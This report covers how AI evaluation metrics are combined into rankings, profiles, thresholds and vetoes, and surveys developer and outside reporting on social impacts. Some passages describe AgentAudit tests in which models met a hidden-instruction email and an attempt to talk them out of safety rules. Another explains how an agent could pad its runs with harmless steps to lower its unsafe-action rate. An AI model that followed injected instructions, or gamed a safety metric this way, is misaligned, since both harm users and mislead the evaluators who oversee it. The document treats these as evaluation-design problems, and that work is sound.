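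The example also shows that ranking discards the size of the differences between models. GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, even though its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Most users would choose GPT-4 without seeing a paradox.

The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. For each subject, they checked every combination of three metrics and three models with complete results. The six metrics they drew from also included the number of output tokens and two measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to text. With 22 models, there were up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if even one of them formed a cycle.

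Cycles are easy to find in these data, but they were much less common in the main experiment, which combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. Pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking, without cycles, in 93.7% of cases, where a case is one combination in one subject. Random rankings of the same sizes would have done so in 66.6%.

### When a new model reorders the old ones

To test stability, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average place on accuracy, time and length, a method equivalent to Borda count. When they added one more model, at least one pair of the original 15 changed order in 44 of the 57 subjects.

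In High School World History, the new model, a version of Llama-2, was the least accurate and came last overall. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Opus one place in the time ranking and left GPT-3.5 where it was. As a result, Opus fell from third to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Counting a subject when only one of 105 pairs reverses is another low bar, but this reversal changed the top five.

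Earlier researchers found the same weakness when combining results from different tasks. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reported in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that removing a low-ranked model from HELM could change which model came first. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) compared several voting rules in *Vote'n'Rank* using GLUE, a benchmark of language tasks with 30 entries on its leaderboard. They started with two randomly chosen entries, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed about eight times on average with Borda count and three with Copeland's rule, which ranks each model by the number of models it beats in pairwise majority votes minus the number that beat it. Copeland's rule still produces a ranking when the pairwise results form a cycle, though the ranking may contain ties.

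Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks in which both kinds of rule run into trouble:

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after adding model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 tie for the best win rate, with 10 wins each. Model 4 doesn't come first on any task, but adding it puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives 17, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the order.) Pairwise majority doesn't rank the first three models either, because the results form a cycle: model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

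Zhang and Hardt then measured how common this instability is. Their diversity score runs from 0, when the models rank the same on every task, to 1, when the rankings agree no more than random ones would. To measure sensitivity in benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would most disturb the order at the top. Across 11 such benchmarks, sensitivity tended to rise with diversity, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.50 for two measures of disturbance. The correlations were higher (0.96 and 0.77) for benchmarks that average scores, where they measured sensitivity by adding random errors to the answer keys.

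Seven of the 11 benchmarks came from HEIM. On HEIM's automatic aesthetics scores, the search reversed the order of 40% of the pairs among the leading models. Because the search was designed to find a set of added models that would disrupt the ranking, ordinary new models would usually disrupt it less.

The trade-off is awkward for a multi-dimensional audit, where auditors measure several dimensions because a model can do well on one and badly on another. But Zhang and Hardt tested each HEIM dimension separately, treating different sets of prompts as the voters. Their results suggest that a ranking across dimensions could be unstable, though they don't show how unstable.

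### Three patterns that prevent cycles

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings is possible. Real metrics are more predictable, since several measures of accuracy usually agree, and larger models are often more accurate but slower. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns, each of which guarantees that pairwise majority meets Arrow's other four conditions, though the first two require an odd number of metrics.

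Rankings are single-peaked when the auditor can arrange the models along a line so that each metric has one best point and the models get worse in both directions from it. If the line runs from small models to large ones, for example, speed might peak at the small end, accuracy at the large end, and value for money in between. Of any three models on the line, the middle one is never the worst on any metric. A cycle requires each of the three models to come last on at least one metric, as happened in Formal Logic, so single-peaked rankings cannot produce one.

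Rankings are **group-separable** when the auditor can split every set of three or more models into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. The higher group can differ between metrics. For example, two large models might each beat two small ones on accuracy but lose to both on speed.

The paper tests a version of distance-restricted rankings in which any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models. All the metrics therefore give the same ranking, except that two neighbouring models may swap places.

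A coherent ranking can still be a poor guide. In the paper's example of a single-peaked case, from the subject Human Aging, the models are two versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Pairwise majority ranks GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 third. Accuracy and time rank the three models in exactly opposite orders, so length decides every comparison. GPT-4-1106 is the most accurate model, but it comes last because its answers are on average about a fortieth of a byte longer than those of GPT-4-0613, which are the shortest. The patterns guarantee that the majority results form a consistent ranking, but not that every metric should count.

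### How often the patterns occur

The 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics make 3,486 settings. The next table counts a setting only if the pattern holds in all 57 subjects.

| Pattern | All 3,486 settings | 415 settings with only accuracy metrics | 3,071 settings with time, length or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 1,426 (40.9%) | 411 (99.0%) | 1,015 (33.1%) |
| Group-separable | 1,208 (34.7%) | 365 (88.0%) | 843 (27.5%) |
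| Distance-restricted | 461 (13.2%) | 329 (79.3%) | 132 (4.3%) |

In 1,620 settings (46.5%), at least one pattern holds throughout. The accuracy result is unsurprising because the four accuracy metrics differ only in details, such as whether extra text after the right answer is allowed.

These near-duplicates also make majority voting look more reliable than it is. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the majority ranking was coherent in 99.94% of cases. The two accuracy metrics usually agree and outvote the efficiency metric, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, the majority ranking was coherent in 80.84% of cases.

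The counts also depend on how the researchers handled equal scores. When they broke ties alphabetically, 40.9% of the settings were single-peaked in every subject, but this fell to an average of 30.3% when they broke ties at random. Comparisons of more models were also single-peaked less often. With three metrics, 92.6% of three-model comparisons were single-peaked, compared with 22.6% of nine-model comparisons. Random rankings would produce only 77.8% and 0.004%, so the metrics have some structure.

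### What this means for ethics metrics

*Beyond Arrow* measures accuracy, time and length in its MMLU experiments. A smaller experiment on classifiers adds robustness to altered data, which is still a measure of performance. The paper tested no measures of bias, toxicity or privacy, so it can't show how often ethics metrics form cycles or follow one of the patterns.

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin and colleagues ranked seven small language models on GLUE performance, four measures of energy and computing time, and three tests of social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. Under a Borda count with weights of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for efficiency and bias, DistilBERT came first and ALBERT second. When the researchers ranked the models within each of the three groups and then combined those rankings with the same weights, ALBERT came first and DistilBERT third. Including efficiency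 and bias changed the winner, and so did ranking within groups first. The paper gives only Borda results for this experiment, so readers can't tell whether pairwise majority would have produced a cycle.

HEIM's published results allow a small test with ethics metrics. Here are the places of six of its image generators, ranked only against one another:

| Model | Prompt alignment | Quality | Gender bias | Skin-tone bias | Toxicity | Borda points |
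|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| DALL-E 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, strong | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, max | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The rows are in order of pairwise majority. The majorities form no cycle even though none of the three patterns holds, so the patterns, while sufficient for a coherent ranking, aren't necessary. Six models from one benchmark can't show whether this result is typical.

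The two rules produce different winners. DALL-E 2 has the most Borda points, but minDALL-E wins by majority because it beats every other model on three of the five metrics. It is the worst of the six models on the other two, following prompts and making realistic pictures. minDALL-E wins only because gender and skin tone count as separate metrics. If the auditor merged them into one representation score and minDALL-E still came first on it, it would tie two to two with every other model.

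Counting votes therefore doesn't remove the problem of weights, and an auditor who wants a different balance has to group the metrics or count some votes more than once.

### Choosing a rule

Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for the three patterns first. If none holds, the auditor can test whether pairwise majority gives a coherent ranking anyway. If it doesn't, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, the auditor can report the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group, and choose from it according to the most important use.

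The paper applied this procedure to three collections of results:

| Results tested | At least one pattern holds | Coherent majority ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models: accuracy, time, length | 3,081 of 4,731 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| Classifiers: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 17 of 63 | 51 | 60 |
| Classifiers: accuracy, training time, test time | 4 of 80 | 40 | 61 |

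In the last row, 19 datasets had no overall winner, but 18 of them produced a shortlist of fewer than all seven classifiers. An auditor who needs only one model can therefore often choose one even when a full ranking is impossible.

The choice also depends on whether developers might try to game the ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many MMLU subjects a developer would have to include in a model's training data to rank it first. They assumed that training on a subject produces a perfect score on it and doesn't affect the other subjects. The median model would need 16 of the 57 subjects if the benchmark averages scores, 29 if it uses pairwise majority and 44.5 if it uses mean win rate. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the figures were 13, 12 and 22. A few perfect scores can raise an average a lot, whereas a high mean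 win rate requires beating many models on many tasks.

Mean win rate is hard to game but sensitive to which models are in the comparison. Stanford cited this sensitivity, and the effect of small score differences on win rates, as reasons for switching to mean scores in HELM Capabilities, a 2025 leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores. Averaging works for language tests with similar scales, but an audit that uses different units would have to normalise the scores before averaging them.

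A single ranking can also fail the people who use it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) treats users as voters. In its example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A standard leaderboard lists them from a to f, so someone from the smaller group who tries only the top three will find none of their favourites. The paper proposes that, for any model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users should prefer it to every model in the top k. The top three in the example break this condition because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Replacing c with f would make the top three meet the condition.

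The same approach could help when a leaderboard serves both advertisers who care mostly about image quality and publishers who care mostly about avoiding stereotypes. The top few places could include a suitable model for each group, even though no single model suits both.

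## Profiles, minimum thresholds and vetoes

A ranking shows which model did best, but even the best model may not be good enough to use. To check whether it is, an auditor can report a profile, with one score per dimension, and set a minimum threshold for each score that matters. The auditor can also add a veto, a rule that caps or cancels the result if the model fails on one dimension, whatever its other scores.

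Of the three HEIM models that each came first under different weights, only Stable Diffusion v2 base has a win rate of at least 0.5 on prompt alignment, quality, gender bias and toxicity. DALL-E 2 fails on gender bias, and DALL-E mini fails on alignment and quality. A buyer who requires that minimum on all four can therefore choose a model without deciding how much image quality makes up for bias. But the lowest of its four win rates is 0.514, so a minimum of 0.52 would have eliminated all three models. Win rates are also relative to the other models tested, so a real minimum needs an absolute measure, such as the share of toxic images.

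### The Vector Institute framework

Raza, Radwan and colleagues at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, describe a detailed design of this kind in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026). Their framework covers language models, models that also handle images or sound, and agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Every system gets a profile with the same eight dimensions.

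| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on the system's main tasks | Share of tasks completed |
| Robustness | Consistency when inputs or conditions change | Share of errors an agent recovers from |
| Safety | Harmful outputs or actions, misuse, privacy leaks | Share of steps that break a safety rule |
| Fairness | Differences in performance or harm between groups | Gap in accuracy between groups |
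| Transparency | Documentation, explanations, honest confidence | Calibration error |
| Governance | Records and controls that let others check the system | Share of test items in the training data |
| Oversight | Whether people can understand, correct and stop the system | Share of risky actions the agent confirms first |
| Efficiency | Time, money and energy | Energy per request |

The tester scores each measure by its own method, then converts the result to a band from 0 to 4. Most percentages use the same ranges for this conversion, and a result exactly on a boundary belongs to the range that starts there.

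| Band | Meaning | If higher is better | If lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent | 80–100% | 0–5% |
| 3 | Good | 60–80% | 5–10% |
| 2 | Adequate | 40–60% | 10–20% |
| 1 | Below expectations | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| 0 | Unacceptable | 0–20% | 40–100% |

The band boundaries are fixed in advance, except on a few measures that use rank. The measures share a scale but aren't equally demanding. CLIPScore, for example, uses the "higher is better" column, and applying the 2.5 multiplier can move the same image from band 1 to band 3. Refusal rates have a target range instead. The default for unsafe requests is 85–95%, so a model that refuses all of them gets a lower mark than one that refuses 90%.

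The fairness measures compare performance between groups and don't count who appears in a set of images. The framework allows extra measures for particular uses, so an auditor could add representation. The band would still depend on the target. A set of images of doctors with 20% women would be in band 1 if the target were equal shares, but in band 2 if it were the makeup of the American workforce.

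Every score in the profile must have a confidence interval, which the tester calculates by repeatedly resampling the test items. The tester writes "not applicable" instead of 0 when no measure suits the type of system, so a chatbot that takes no actions doesn't fail a test of risky actions. The framework has no default weights. Anyone who needs a summary for a decision may calculate a weighted score, but has to declare and justify the weights before scoring begins.

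An audit needs to distinguish "not applicable" from "not measured". *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, an agent readiness score that blocks release when evidence on a required dimension is missing. This rule is sensible when a developer could supply the evidence and hasn't, but it would make no sense for a dimension that doesn't apply.

### Three vetoes

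Raza and colleagues let three measures override the normal bands:

- **Contamination of 0.40 or more.** If at least 40% of a benchmark's items were in the training data, the tester withdraws the score and marks the property it measured "not applicable".
- **An unsafe-action rate of 0.20 or more.** The safety dimension gets band 0, and the tester flags the system as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions.
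- **Confirmation gating below 0.80.** If the agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions, oversight can't rise above band 1.

Contamination below the rule's threshold can still raise a model's score by a whole band. A model that has memorised 39 of 100 test questions and can answer half of the others scores about 70%, which is band 3, although its real ability is in band 2. Above the threshold, the result is marked "not applicable", the same mark used for a test that never suited the system, so readers can't tell that contamination was the reason.

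Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in real deployments and call such testing an essential next step. They describe the boundaries as defaults that later versions may change.

### A cap on the total score

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads the record of an agent's run, gives it ten scores from 0 to 100 and combines them in a weighted mean. So that high scores elsewhere can't offset a serious failure, the program caps the composite at 30 if any of three critical scores is 29.9 or lower: security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent accurately reports what its tools returned) and execution integrity (whether it keeps to the expected steps).

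The three critical scores have only 22% of the weight. Without the cap, an agent could get 0 on all of them and still score 78 overall. The list of critical scores is debatable because it leaves out instruction integrity, where a score near 0 means that an attacker's instructions replaced the user's. An agent with 0 on instruction integrity and 100 on everything else would score 85 overall.

Nag and colleagues tested five language models on nine tasks. GPT-5's score was capped for a critical failure on two of them, an email containing hidden instructions and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules, yet it averaged 80.6. Averaging capped scores lets good results on other tasks make up for a critical failure, which the cap was meant to prevent. Reporting the number of capped tasks next to the average would show these failures.

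The email task also shows how much a veto depends on the score that triggers it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, but AgentAudit's separate classification of behaviour labelled it as having understood and followed the malicious instruction. Either a successful attack failed to trigger the cap or the classification is wrong. A wrong classification is plausible, because Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 got the same label on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, and each model tried each task only once.

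### Just above and just below the line

Suppose a publisher has an agent that generates illustrations and posts them on its website. Two versions of the agent differ by one percentage point on the Vector Institute's measures and by a tenth of a point on AgentAudit's security score. Assume that safety and oversight each depend on one measure, and that the other nine AgentAudit scores are all 90.

| Measure | Version A | Result | Version B | Result |
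|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that break a safety rule | 19% | Safety band 2 | 20% | Safety band 0 |
| Risky actions confirmed first | 80% | Oversight band 4 | 79% | Oversight band 1 |
| AgentAudit security score | 30.0 | Composite 85.2 | 29.9 | Composite 30 |

These jumps are cliff effects, in which a tiny change in the measurement produces a large change in the result. The vetoes lower safety by two bands and oversight by three, whereas ordinary banding would have lowered each by one.

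Even so, a weighted summary can hide the vetoes. If the other six dimensions are all in band 3 and the auditor weights all eight equally, version A averages 3.0 and version B averages 2.4. A reader who sees only the average might think version B is adequate and miss the flag against deploying it, so the auditor has to show the flag wherever the average appears.

An auditor can use a sliding cap to remove the cliff from a composite score. If the composite may be at most 20 points above the lowest critical score, version A gets 50 and version B gets 49.9. Bousetouane reports two scores, one with the cap and one without. The capped score determines whether the agent can be released, while the uncapped one shows a developer whether a blocked agent is improving. But the decision to deploy is still yes or no, so some cliff will remain.

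### Measurement error near a threshold

If a test covers 500 steps, an agent with a true unsafe-action rate of 19% will reach the 20% threshold by chance about 30% of the time, and one with a true rate of 21% will stay below it about 27% of the time. These figures assume that steps are independent, but steps from the same task usually aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Lonkar would have the auditor compare the upper end of the confidence interval, instead of the measured rate, with the limit. With 500 steps and a one-sided 95% interval, an agent would need a measured rate of about 17% or lower to pass a 20% limit. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can reduce the margin by running more tests.

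Strict limits need large samples even when nothing goes wrong. If a test finds no errors in n independent cases, it shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most η only if:

n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − η)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 error-free cases. A limit of 0.1% requires about 2,995. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in five such limits at once can divide the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally among them, and each 1% limit then requires 459 error-free cases.

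### Gaming a threshold

A developer can also exploit chance by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. The agent with a true rate of 21% has about an 80% chance of passing at least once in five tests. Raza and colleagues plan for an independent evaluator to repeat 2% of submissions, with extra attention to those close to a veto. That could expose a lucky result, but most submissions would not be retested.

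Repeating the test doesn't help if the agent is designed to pass it. The unsafe-action rate is a share of all steps, so harmless extra steps lower it. An agent that breaks a rule in 20 of 100 steps has a rate of 20% and gets band 0. If it adds ten pointless steps, the rate drops to 18.2% and it gets band 2, although it does just as much harm. The framework also measures wasted steps, but if 100 steps was the shortest route, the agent's efficiency falls only to 91%, which is still "excellent". Counting unsafe actions per task would prevent this.

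### Who justifies the line

The European Union's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that even when a model is compared with people, someone still has to choose between the average person and the best one, and decide whether the model needs to do better than either. In China, the Standardization Administration's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard for generative AI services in effect since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. This percentage pools all the risks, so a service could fail badly on one of them and still pass. For accuracy and reliability, the standard calls for improvements but sets no minimum.

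Developers mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with uneven results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases from April 2026. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed TLO, a test of cyberattack skills, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts but triggered no step under Anthropic's safety policy, which had no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that even when a developer has a threshold, it can be set too high to catch the danger.

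*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds are hard to connect to any particular harm because they are only proxies for risk. The Vector Institute's 20% limit has a similar weakness. An agent with an unsafe-action rate of 19% is rated "adequate", but if its steps are independent, it will break a safety rule at least once in 88% of ten-step tasks.

A company can instead work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose the publisher generates 1,000 illustrations a month, its editors catch nine in ten harmful ones, and it will accept one a month reaching readers. The generator can then produce at most ten harmful illustrations a month, a limit of 1%. Others can dispute the acceptable harm or the editors' success rate, which is easier than disputing an unexplained 1%. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) also recommends examining the failures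 by hand before deciding whether they are tolerable, since a percentage doesn't show how serious they are.

### How often a veto changes the result

A veto has no effect if the systems it would stop fail anyway. Bousetouane tested the ProofAgent Index on 12 versions of an agent and reports that capping the scores of blocked versions slightly improved the index's ability to predict failures, from 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the published scores are identical with and without the cap, because all six blocked versions already scored below it. The test therefore provides no evidence that the cap helped.

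*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. To pass, a result needs an overall score of at least 85% and at least 3 out of 5 on every component. Removing the component minimum changed the outcome of only 5 of 1,463 runs. The overall threshold mattered far more, with 53.86% of runs passing at 75%, 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The ranking of the agents hardly changed between 75% and 90%, so the exact threshold matters less to a buyer who only wants the best agent than to one who wants to know whether an agent is good enough.

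Hospital ratings show how much the form of a veto matters. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an American government agency, gives hospitals one to five stars. Some received five stars despite being in the lowest quarter for safety. CMS (2026) therefore introduced a four-star limit for hospitals in that quarter, and CMS (2025) had announced that an automatic one-star reduction would follow in later years. According to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, the limit would have changed 14 of 2,847 ratings in the 2024 data, and the reduction would have changed 459. Both rules are relative, as win rates are, so some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter.

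### One number or a profile

The case for a single number is that people have to choose. A buyer comparing ten systems on the Vector Institute's dimensions has 80 bands to read, and few will study them all. Readers of a profile also apply their own weights. An editor who remembers one embarrassing picture may care about toxicity above everything else, and nobody will know that this decided the purchase. The weights in a composite are at least public, so others can challenge them.

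But a single number can combine properties that should be reported separately. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests, and found that its overall score doesn't measure one property. Two models with the same score can have different weaknesses, most clearly on the questions about copyright. A publisher worried about copied text would need those results separately. An auditor who publishes a single number should also publish the profile of separate scores, because readers can't recover it from the composite.

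*Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a way to publish both. It displays a benchmark's average but labels it as a summary and excludes it from wider leaderboards, so that the average isn't counted as another independent test.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends making the decision in two stages. Reviewers first reject any system with an unacceptable failure, such as clear discrimination or a breach of the law, and they don't treat missing evidence as a pass. They then compare the remaining systems, using weights if they wish, and record their reasons and any dissent. This record addresses the problem of hidden weights, since a later reader can see why one system was chosen. A regulator deciding only whether a product may go on sale can stop after the first stage, but a buyer choosing one product needs both.

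## Who audits which dimensions, and what gets published

A buyer can apply a threshold only to a published score. The score may come from the developer (first-party evaluation) or from someone else (third-party evaluation). The two kinds of evaluation cover different dimensions, and a few dimensions get almost no coverage from either.

### How much detail the reports contain

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses Solaiman and colleagues' seven categories of social impact to compare the reports that developers released with 186 models, such as technical reports and blog posts, with 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 from developers. The other 20 combined a developer's results for its own model with its results for other companies' models.

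Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 in every category:

| Score | What the report contains | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No mention of bias |
| 1 | A vague mention | A warning that the model may be biased |
| 2 | A concrete result with little explanation | A percentage on a named benchmark |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context | The percentage, with the prompts, settings and method |

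For environmental and financial costs, they gave credit for details of hardware and resource use, since no benchmark applies.

First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party reports scored 2.64. In a regression, first-party reports had roughly 9 to 106 times lower odds of a higher score, depending on the category.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included every official release for the models on their list, so a developer that published nothing about privacy got a 0. But they found third-party papers by searching for evaluations in each category, so a paper that evaluated nothing would rarely have been included. The comparison shows that outsiders who evaluate something usually describe it well, but not that they have evaluated most models. Outsiders concentrate on popular models from the United States and China.

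The 0.77 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives the same number as the average for academic developers alone. Industry and non-profit developers average 0.56 and governments 0.36, and the paper's quarterly figures for all 186 models work out to an average of 0.56. The higher number may include reports that developers published after release. With either number, the average first-party report scores lower than a vague mention would.

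Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed the reports are, not whether the evaluations are sound. A report that fully described a flawed metric, such as T2I-BiasBench's "bias amplification", could still score 3. Its readers would have enough information to find the flaw, unlike readers of a report that scored 1.

### Which categories developers report

The averages in the next table combine the paper's quarterly figures for first-party reports at release. "Sensitive content" is the category closest to toxicity, and the last column also includes ten models from before 2022.

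| Category | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, first three quarters (47) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Disparate performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Bias and representational harms | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
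| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Only 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either.

Reporting on bias and environmental impact declined, though not steadily. The environmental average recovered to 0.79 in the last quarter of 2024, then fell to 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025. The bias average rose to 1.09 in that quarter, its highest since early 2023, but only 11 models came out then.

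These averages also depend on which developers release models, so following one developer over time is more informative. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

The gaps also differ between developers. Among the 16 selected, Google had the highest overall average (1.30) and Meta the highest for environmental costs (2.75). Anthropic averaged 1.22 for bias but 0 for environmental costs and labour. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, averaged 1.5 for environmental costs but 0 for bias. Its bias average doesn't separate image generators from language models, so the 0 may not describe what the company published about Stable Diffusion.

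Some of the annotations could be contested. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of the research coalition had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and report that they applied the same procedure to every source. A second annotator independently scored 390 items as a check.

### What ten self-audits tested

A developer can report an evaluation fully and still test the wrong situations. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten self-audits of language models, meaning the evaluations that a company runs as part of a release. Five came from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. Shieh and Monroe-White looked for tests of social bias and discrimination and found 23, of which 14 used public benchmarks. They sorted the tests into six groups:

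| What the test checks | Developers that used it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses harmful requests | All four |
| Whether it produces toxic text | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Whether it picks stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions | Google, Meta, Anthropic |
| Whether its tone changes when it writes about different social groups | Google, Meta |
| Whether it gets people's gender right in translation | Google |
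| Whether its yes-or-no decisions change with a person's identity | Anthropic |

By their count, 17 of the 23 tests are designed around a hostile user, an attempt to provoke a biased answer, or openly harmful starting material. They found few tests of ordinary use in education, creative work or public policy, where someone with no bad intentions might get a biased result.

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. In one such story, from earlier research by Shieh and others, John is the star and Maria, who recently moved from Mexico, is struggling. The request is harmless and the story contains no toxic language, so neither a refusal test nor a toxicity detector would flag it. This representational bias becomes visible only across many stories, in which names such as Juan mostly belong to the struggling students.

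Shieh and Monroe-White also found that the tests often depended on other companies' models. Anthropic used conversations that an OpenAI tool had labelled for toxicity, and OpenAI used a benchmark built on scores from Google's Perspective API, a toxicity detector. A bias in one detector can therefore carry over to several developers' audits. For example, a known problem with Perspective-style detectors is that they can flag people's accounts of racism they have suffered because the accounts quote slurs.

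The review covers models up to about Claude 3, from 2024, so current self-audits may be better. Which tests assume hostility is a matter of judgment, and Shieh and Monroe-White say the 17 tests do so "to varying extents". Developers need to know whether a model will help a burglar, but most of these tests would miss a model that refuses to do so and still gives teachers skewed stories.

### Developers' reasons for the gaps

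To find out why reporting is so uneven, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. Several blamed a lack of methods, saying they had no good tests for most of the categories and that designing one takes a long time. A non-profit developer said it lacked the research staff. Bias was especially difficult to test because it depends so much on context.

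Other explanations were about incentives. One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Companies test for toxic content because an offensive output can embarrass them, and corporate risk management already covers that risk. Unequal performance between groups carries less risk to their reputation. One person said their company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another called environmental impact a "touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

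Ten people are too few to represent the industry, and few of them came from outside Europe and North America, but their accounts fit the scores. A lack of methods may explain why privacy and labour have always scored low. It is a poor explanation for environmental costs, because developers already knew how to report them and did so in much more detail in 2022 than in 2025.

A developer that reports honestly on bias may give critics and lawyers material to use against it, a risk that a competitor can avoid by not reporting. Reuel and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for good-faith reporting, along with standard templates and shared systems for reporting energy and computing use. They warn that such requirements could encourage superficial compliance and burden small developers more.

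### What outsiders can't measure

Outsiders can test an image generator's outputs and, if its parameters are public, run it on their own hardware to measure the electricity it uses per image. They depend on the developer to disclose how much energy training used and how much data workers were paid.

Partial disclosure may not be enough. To estimate emissions, an evaluator needs to know the amount of computing and the local power supply, but one interviewee said some computing providers won't reveal even a data centre's postcode. To assess labour, an outsider would need to know how many people did which tasks and in which countries.

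Data sources are a similar case. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models a score of 0 for disclosing how the company acquires training data. OpenAI's documentation mentioned public internet data, partners, users and human trainers, but that list is too general for a photographer to find out whether their pictures are in the data, or for an auditor to find out how the trainers were treated.

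Developers have a commercial reason to keep this information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. The company's alternative is to show confidential information to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. This could also solve the access problem for energy and labour, if evaluators examine them.

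### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices or systems and see information that ordinary outside testers don't. Their use expanded quickly in late 2026:

| Evaluator and developer | Arrangement | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risk assessments |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Partnership led by Faculty, its AI business | Red-teaming, value alignment, safeguards |
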